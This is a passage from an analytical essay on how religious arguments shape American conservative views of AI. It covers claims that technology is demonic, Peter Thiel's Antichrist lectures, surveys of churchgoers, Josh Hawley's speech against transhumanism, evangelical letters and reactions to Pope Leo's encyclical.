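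Allen admitted to Hearts of Oak in 2023 that many people "even in the War Room crowd" found transhumanism abstract and not worth their attention. Two years later he told Salon that some ordinary conservatives neither knew nor cared about the technology, and that Alex Jones of InfoWars took the singularity, a predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence, "entirely too seriously". Allen's accounts of this indifference deserve some weight, because he had every reason to exaggerate interest in his subject.

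The clips of Bannon are weaker evidence because Media Matters, the liberal watchdog that selected them, looks for alarming material. They prove that he has said these things on air, but not how often he says them or whether he persuades anyone.

### The same argument elsewhere in conservative media

Other conservative outlets have used the idea of a rival religion, usually alongside more worldly concerns. CBN News presented Allen's book as an exposé of a "globalist agenda" and linked to a story about vaccine passports. The Christian podcaster Jonathan Pageau interviewed Allen in April 2025, and according to *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (Pageau, 2025), they discussed subjects ranging from "the myth of the disembodied mind" to AI warfare and Project Stargate, a huge data-centre venture.

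A 1 May essay in The Patriot Post (2026) treats the contest with China, Russia and Iran over AI as real and urgent, but argues that a deeper one is under way over human identity and the Christian faith. Blaze Media's magazine explicitly divides the AI war into a "material" theatre, concerned with water, electricity and jobs, and a "spiritual" one, which includes the question of whether superintelligence would be a god.

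Some of these writers clearly think the spiritual conflict matters more. But traffic figures don't show whether readers share the articles because of their electricity bills or because they fear a false god.

### Demons, genes and tools

The claim that technology is literally demonic is older than chatbots, and its best-known proponents worried mostly about genetic engineering. Thomas Horn, an evangelical publisher, was the central figure in a loose network with its own television outlet, a book imprint called Defender and an annual 1,000-ticket prophecy conference in Colorado. Horn drew on Genesis 6 and 1 Enoch, an ancient Jewish book that most churches leave out of the Bible. In Enoch, angels called Watchers desert heaven and father hybrid children with human women. Horn believed that genetic engineers, directed by demons, were about to create such hybrids again.

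He also suggested that the mark of the beast might be a change to a person's DNA. On this view, someone with animal genes would no longer be entirely human and so could not be saved. This makes salvation depend on the genome, which is hard to reconcile with the Christian belief that God saves people by grace. It would also mean that a doctor could damn a baby by giving it the wrong genetic treatment.

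AI was a small part of what these writers opposed. Several of them, including the brothers Phillip and Paul Collins, traced transhumanism, Darwinism, New Age spirituality and the eighteenth-century revolutions to a single "religion of man". They thought it began when the serpent in Genesis 3 promised Eve that people would be as gods. They therefore considered it satanic for people to try to become more than God had made them.

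Transhumanists occasionally gave these critics material. In 1991 the philosopher Max More published an essay called "In Praise of the Devil", which made Lucifer a symbol of reason. More was an atheist being provocative, but Horn treated the essay as typical of the movement. Much of the network's writing seems to be an attempt to explain why Western society had drifted away from Christianity. If that was their main concern, AI was a late addition to an argument they would have made anyway.

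Allen shares some of these themes but blames human ambition, while Horn blamed Satan. In one sentence to Hearts of Oak, Allen mentioned both the devil "coming through" satanic entertainment and Christ coming through a preacher on a screen. His point was that the screen changes the viewer in either case.

Some Christians on the right, including Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, reject outright the claim that AI is demonic. In *The Neo-Amish Mindset*, Torba argues that this claim "conflates tools with their misuse", because the Bible locates moral failure in human hearts. He thinks believers who dismiss AI as the Antichrist's herald are neglecting their duty to shape it, and he points out that the early Christians used Roman roads even though pagans had built them. He calls the fear of machines itself idolatrous. He wants Christians to copy the Amish, who ask whether a technology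 will strengthen their community and faith before they adopt it. He still rejects transhumanism as an assault on the image of God.

Torba's distinction between a tool and its misuse is an argument against the view that AI is evil in itself, but not against the belief that demons use AI, since a demon would also be misusing a tool. He weakens the distinction when he describes smartphones and social media as systems "designed to manipulate" rather than neutral tools. He can blame the designers for that, but then users have less reason to feel safe.

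The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, is milder. It advises readers to welcome technologies that heal and to be careful once enhancement starts to replace healing.

### Prophecy on the side of the technologists

Religious language can also make AI attractive. On 17 September 2026 the evangelist Lance Wallnau, a prominent Trump supporter, urged Christians to register for his conference, saying God was about to pour out "an upgraded AI supernatural prophetic capacity". He appears to have been using AI's appeal to promote a spiritual gift, and he gave no sign of fearing the technology. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one promotional clip quoted in *Lance Wallnau Says God Will Give Christians 'An Upgraded AI Supernatural Prophetic'*, a post by People For, a group that campaigns against him.

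Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and has close ties to Trump and Vance, lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025 and in Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he argued that nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential. He fears that people who dread such a catastrophe will hand power to anyone who promises to prevent it. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that he thinks limits on technology threaten to bring about worldwide totalitarian rule.

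The Antichrist that Thiel describes would be a popular ruler. Thiel models him on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). In the story, the Antichrist boasts that Christ brought the sword and he will bring peace. Thiel calls the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires" of the Antichrist, though he doesn't think they know whom they serve. In a talk on 15 September 2025, quoted by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist would once have been an evil scientist but is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

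In Nashville, Peter Thiel accused Pope Leo of using AI to distract people from the church's child abuse scandals, and Barack Obama of using it because the Democrats had no ideas. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) drew on recordings obtained by Politico, although the organisers had banned recording. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026), a hostile eyewitness account for Baptist News Global, adds that guards made the audience hand over notebooks, pens and Bibles on the first night.

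Thiel's argument depends on the premise that only something like a world government can restrain AI. A state law that makes a chatbot company liable for harm to children is far from a world government. Wright recalled that fear of nuclear war was widespread in the 1950s and that the great powers agreed to prevent it. They did so without becoming one state. Tuddenham also notes critics' complaint that Thiel's Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses.

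Fellow Christians have been suspicious of Thiel. Blaze Media's *Silicon Valley 'Christian' goes viral for chilling AI-Antichrist theory* put the word "Christian" in quotation marks, pointed to his liking for transhumanism and introduced a segment in which the conservative host Allie Beth Stuckey tested his theory against scripture. Leonardo de Chirico, in Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), thinks Thiel wants to lead a movement that combines beliefs about the end times with rule by the rich. Smiley argues that Thiel himself is a good candidate for the Antichrist, given his fortune, his influence and the technology he supplies for watching citizens.

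The Antichrist label is suspiciously easy to apply to opposing sides. Bannon sees the Antichrist in the AI laboratories, Thiel sees him among the people who want to restrain them, and Smiley sees him in Thiel. Revelation 13 fits Bannon's version slightly better, since the second beast wins people over with wonders and a speaking image, and nothing in the chapter suggests that he suppresses inventions. But a Christian could believe the whole chapter and still not know whether to support an AI safety bill.

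Wright calls the Antichrist's identity "a very American question". He connects it with dispensationalism, a way of reading the Bible that divides history into eras and emphasizes the order of events in the end times. He told his podcast audience that British Christians hardly discuss the question. He does not invoke the Antichrist in his own objection to handing responsibility over to AI.

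## What surveys and political reactions show about religious influence

### Churchgoers' worries about AI

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports on an online survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month, conducted from 2 to 7 September 2025. In the survey, 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", about half of them strongly. Concern was higher among respondents with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among the rest (55%). Lifeway defined evangelical beliefs as strong agreement with four statements about the Bible, evangelism, the cross and salvation.

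Evangelical belief is therefore associated with more concern, but most of the concern exists without it. The overall figure is halfway between the two groups' figures, which implies that the groups are about the same size. If evangelicals were no more worried than the others, the overall figure would fall by only about six points.

The 12-point gap may not be due to belief, either. Churchgoers with some college education but no degree were 11 points more likely to be concerned than those with a bachelor's degree, and Southerners were 8 points more likely than Midwesterners. Lifeway compared these groups one characteristic at a time, so differences in schooling or region could explain some of the evangelical gap. Political differences could also contribute, but Lifeway gave no figures by party.

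Everyone in the sample goes to church, so the survey can't show whether churchgoers worry more than other people. The wording of the questions also matters, because a Christian may fear that chatbots will spread bad theology and still want American companies to build them as fast as they can.

Lifeway also telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors that month. Christianity Daily reported that 84% of them worried about errors in what AI produces and 81% about checking its sources. The theological concern, that God has always communicated through human beings and AI is not a person, was the least common of the six reported, at 55%. Evangelical pastors were only slightly more likely to choose it than mainline pastors (58% against 51%). According to Christianity Today (2026), 10% of the pastors used AI regularly, 32% were experimenting with it, and 18% deliberately avoided it.

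Barna Group, a Christian research firm, found more enthusiasm. It surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025, according to Christianity Daily. *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds*, published by 99.5 The Word, reports that 54% of practising Christians said they would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on having a sense of meaning or purpose, and 48% would trust it on growing spiritually. Barna's research partner, Gloo, sells technology to churches and so has a commercial interest in Christians being open to AI.

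The same survey also produced results that Gloo can't have wanted. Of the practising Christians, 83% were concerned that AI would misrepresent scripture, and 72% that it would begin to act as a replacement for God. The second figure is the closest thing to a measure of how far the charge of idolatry has spread among churchgoers. Since 54% trust AI's advice about meaning and 72% worry that it will replace God, at least a quarter must do both. Barna's Daniel Copeland called the findings "genuinely confounding", but they need not be contradictory. Someone who has had good advice from a chatbot may see more clearly than most how a lonelier person could come to depend on it.

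Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reported that 73% of the 5,023 American adults Pew Research Center surveyed in June 2025 thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. This is weak evidence of religious objection, because some unbelievers presumably don't want anyone advising people about God, and 66% of respondents also wanted to keep AI from judging whether two people could fall in love. Many Americans seem to want AI kept out of intimate matters generally.

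### Separating religion from party

None of these surveys compares churchgoing Republicans with otherwise similar Republicans who never attend church. The tables in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lack this comparison, because they divide respondents by party but not by religion.

In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, compared with 42% of independents and 49% of Democrats. If religion drove most American concern about AI, we would expect Republicans to be nearer the top, because white evangelicals are among the most Republican groups in the country. However, the average could hide a split between anxious churchgoers and relaxed secular Republicans, and loyalty to a president who favours the industry may lower the Republican figure.

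Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll opposed building a data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. Given a list of three possible reasons, 72% of the opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list included no religious reasons, but conservative Christians often give secular reasons even when writing for each other. In *Americans' Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), published in the Family Research Council's The Washington Stand, council fellow Robert Maginnis said there were legitimate questions about privacy, employment, human autonomy, national security and relationships. The reporter added chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, automated scams, AI in schools, and data centres.

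Academic researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of religion. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate how religious they were and how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, such as faked election images, lost jobs and robots that become conscious. The researchers estimated the effect of religiosity while holding party, education, income, race and gender constant.

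Each step up in religiosity was associated with 0.08 of a point more concern. That amounts to about half a point between the least and the most religious people, compared with a 0.27-point difference between women and men. Being a Republican made no detectable difference to concern. Despite the link with concern, religiosity had no detectable relation to support for further AI development.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The results table has no row for age, and older Americans tend to be both more religious and warier of AI, so the estimate may be too high. But Palm and colleagues also controlled for people's trust in science and their preference for caution. If religion makes people distrust science, and that makes them distrust AI, controlling for trust in science removes part of religion's effect from the estimate. They also cite a 2023 paper by Karataş and Cutright, which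 found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI.

Religion seems to matter more clearly when people are asked about machines with minds. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could perceive and feel from a first-person point of view. The more religious respondents were, the more they supported regulating and banning such systems, in an analysis that controlled for age, gender, politics and use of AI but not education. Still, one would expect a doctrine about the unique standing of human beings to affect views on this question.

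Religion may help explain an odd result from an earlier survey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used mid-2023 responses from 1,099 adults. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to support bans on advanced AI, but no more likely to support slowing AI down. One of the three proposed bans was on developing sentience in machines. The researchers did not control for religion, so it could account for some of the difference between conservatives and liberals, but this is a guess, and the difference was small.

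All three academic surveys predate the Republican quarrel of 2026, as does the American Bible Society's January 2024 poll of 2,506 adults. In that poll, practising Christians were more sceptical of AI than Americans as a whole, according to The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public*. Public opinion of AI has become a good deal more negative since then, and those who changed their minds may have done so for different reasons.

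### Hawley against the transhumanists

Senator Josh Hawley made the fullest religious case against transhumanism by an elected Republican on 4 September 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He opened with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who searches for a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. Hawley drew the moral that "we are creatures, not deities", and said the "tech barons of Silicon Valley" had resumed the king's quest. Like Joe Allen on War Room, he presented transhumanism as a religion and traced it to Julian Huxley.

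Hawley then turned to class. Huxley wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley focused on the word "few". He argued that transhumanists want to overcome the common limits of mankind, which means replacing common people and ruling in their place. This is close to Pope Leo's warning about people who can't overcome their limits, and it has the same gap, because someone can hate ageing without despising the old. Hawley had good evidence about Huxley, a eugenicist who put the "quality of people" above quantity, but much less about the engineers who work on AI today.

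Most of his other reasons were secular. He said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work, that AI companies had trained their models on stolen writing, and that Meta's internal rules had let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. A listener could reject his story about Gilgamesh and still share these concerns. He also said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If so, the harm doesn't depend on the boosters' religious beliefs.

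He made four requests:

- **Work:** Reserve most jobs for human beings, including driving, signing contracts and advising on critical medical treatment.
- **Data:** Give people property rights in some of their data, and repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.
- **Oversight:** Make companies report when they replace workers with machines, have the government inspect the most advanced systems, and set technical standards to protect minors.
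- **State laws:** Let the states keep regulating AI until Congress acts.

Only Senator Josh Hawley's first point had its own religious reason, that God gave Adam and Eve purposeful work. He closed with a broader reason, that Americans let no man or class of men rule over them because there is only one God, which would count equally against a king. *ICYMI* (2025), a summary his office released four days later, quoted the lines about creatures and gods but put "AI Threatens the Working Man" in the headline.

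Other speakers at the conference joined Hawley in denouncing transhumanism, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. But a writer for The American Conservative called transhumanism "a fringe notion" and thought it silly to treat it as conservatism's main enemy. The writer argued that conservatives have been looking for an ideological opponent to replace communism, and that Hawley wants transhumanism to be that opponent. That would explain why Hawley spent so long on Huxley in a speech about jobs and children, though it doesn't make his faith any less sincere.

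Hawley's fourth request defended a victory he had already won that summer, when the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But by November, according to WORD FM's *Trump Drafting Executive Order that Could Block State AI Laws*, Trump was considering an order that would let the federal government sue states over their AI laws and withhold some broadband funding. The White House's framework of March 2026 again asked Congress to override those laws. Hawley has kept making the argument, and in 2026 he told a gala held by American Compass, a populist think tank, that the country's "founding covenant" should guide AI policy.

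### The letter to Trump and the call for a prohibition

The evangelicals who wrote to Trump on 21 May 2025 were much friendlier to the industry. Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) was signed by the head of the Assemblies of God, Doug Clay, among others, but the leading names were Johnnie Moore, who had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, who had spoken at his first inauguration. They did not want AI to slow down, and wrote "We must win" about the race to develop it.

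They asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or use an existing body, so that ethicists and people of faith could advise on what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their concerns were mostly secular. They cited AI researchers' warnings of massive human suffering and Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment. Their religious language mainly concerned Trump, whom they believed "Divine Providence" had put in place to guide AI. They said that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world without work, and mentioned "profound theological and ethical questions" without naming them. They did not mention the image of God, idolatry or the Antichrist.

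One reason may be the letter's source. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that journalists received it from the Future of Life Institute, a secular organisation that campaigns against the risk of AI destroying humanity. He saw this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. The pastors may well have believed everything in the letter, but it is poor evidence that evangelicals came to these worries through scripture. Perrigo also noted that the request was far from White House policy, since Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation would endanger America's lead over China.

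Five months later the institute organised a bolder demand, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". The signatories include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

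The sentence contains no religious reason, so people with very different motives could sign it. Bannon can want a prohibition because he thinks laboratories are building the Antichrist, while a scientist can want one because she doubts that anyone can control the result. Even the evangelical signatories gave reasons that an atheist could share. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Moore repeating the letter's line about uncontrollable machines and adding that superintelligence would be "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, said that racing to build it could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering.

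Kim and Moore did argue as believers that same week. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reported that they were in Rome on 23 October to sign a separate statement on the ethics of AI with other Christian and Jewish leaders. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) recalled that the signatories agreed on five principles, beginning with accuracy and transparency. He wrote that AI offers "transformational opportunities" and needs a "pro-human worldview" to direct it.

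The United States has adopted no such prohibition. Kim next took up a narrower question, whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. In November 2025 he joined other faith leaders in a letter on the subject, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group opposed to pre-emption. The other signatories included several rabbis and the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, so the letter is weak evidence about the right in particular. But Kim heads the country's best-known evangelical association, and by signing he joined a fight that Hawley was also waging.

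### The right and the encyclical

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, looked to the church rather than Washington for moral leadership on AI in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, as Devan Patel recalled in the Washington Examiner. The interview took place a year before *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared, when nobody yet knew what position Pope Leo would take. Vance did not promise to follow him on regulation.

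Patel saw Leo's encyclical as the leadership Vance had asked for. He cited two bills in Congress as evidence that populists and the pope could work together. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give developers a duty of care towards minors, and the CHATBOT Act would strengthen parents' oversight. He also thought that Leo's warnings about surveillance gave America a moral vocabulary to use against China. But child protection is the easiest issue to agree on, and few secular voters would need an encyclical to persuade them to support it.

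Other conservatives read the document as a rebuke to more than the technology industry. The *Washington Examiner*'s "Pope Leo's AI critique isn't just for tech bros" argued that Silicon Valley had inherited an older mistake, the modern habit of thinking of a person as an intellect with a body attached.

The hostile reactions varied a good deal in quality. Wolfgang (2026), a conservative Catholic activist in Connecticut, collected some of the worst in *Pope Leo*, a defence of the encyclical. One critic disliked the encyclical because of who liked it. Others thought the phrase "structures of sin" was Marxist, though Leo was citing John Paul II, an enemy of communism. Wolfgang also thought it ridiculous to complain that the encyclical reads like a think-tank paper.

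A more serious objection concerns world government. UnHerd's *Will Pope Leo divide the Right?* (2026) brought together Michael Knowles of The Daily Wire and UnHerd's American editor, Sohrab Ahmari, to discuss the populist right's divisions over global regulation of technology and "transnational governance". Populists have spent years attacking international bodies, and Leo wants such bodies to apply shared standards to AI. Someone can accept everything he teaches about the human person and still reject that proposal, because the doctrine of the image of God doesn't determine whether international bodies or American states should write the rules.

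Wolfgang admires the document and is unusually frank about how he reads it. When Leo writes about the ideological bias of AI's makers, Wolfgang thinks of the censorship he believes conservatives have suffered. When Leo warns about disinformation, he thinks of Hunter Biden's laptop, though he admits that the pope probably doesn't. Wolfgang, at least, illustrates the church's principles with examples from an existing political grievance. He also praises Leo for separating the "antihuman and Antichrist ideology" of some technologists from the technology itself.

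Pope Leo's influence on the right is limited. In a PRRI survey reported by Baptist News Global in 2026, 75% of white Catholics viewed him favourably, compared with 41% of white evangelicals. Republicans were among the few groups that did not prefer him to Trump. Evangelicals who distrust AI probably did not get that view from the pope, and they already had their own statements dating from 2019.

Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, thinks conservatives have also misjudged the people who build AI. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026), he accepts that transhumanism has a following in the industry but argues that many people at the AI labs share the church's view of the human person. If so, Hawley's account of a transhumanist "tech class" is badly exaggerated, and Christians could find allies inside the companies.

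Camosy has some first-hand knowledge, because he was among the Catholic scholars who filed a brief in Anthropic's case against the Department of War, and the company then invited him to a gathering of faith leaders. On the other side, Wolfgang quotes the head of a San Francisco AI firm as saying that people there talk matter-of-factly about building "a machine God". Both descriptions could be accurate, since the labs employ thousands of people. But nobody in this argument has counted how many employees fit each description, and a theologian invited to a company to discuss ethics will mostly meet the employees who wanted him to come.
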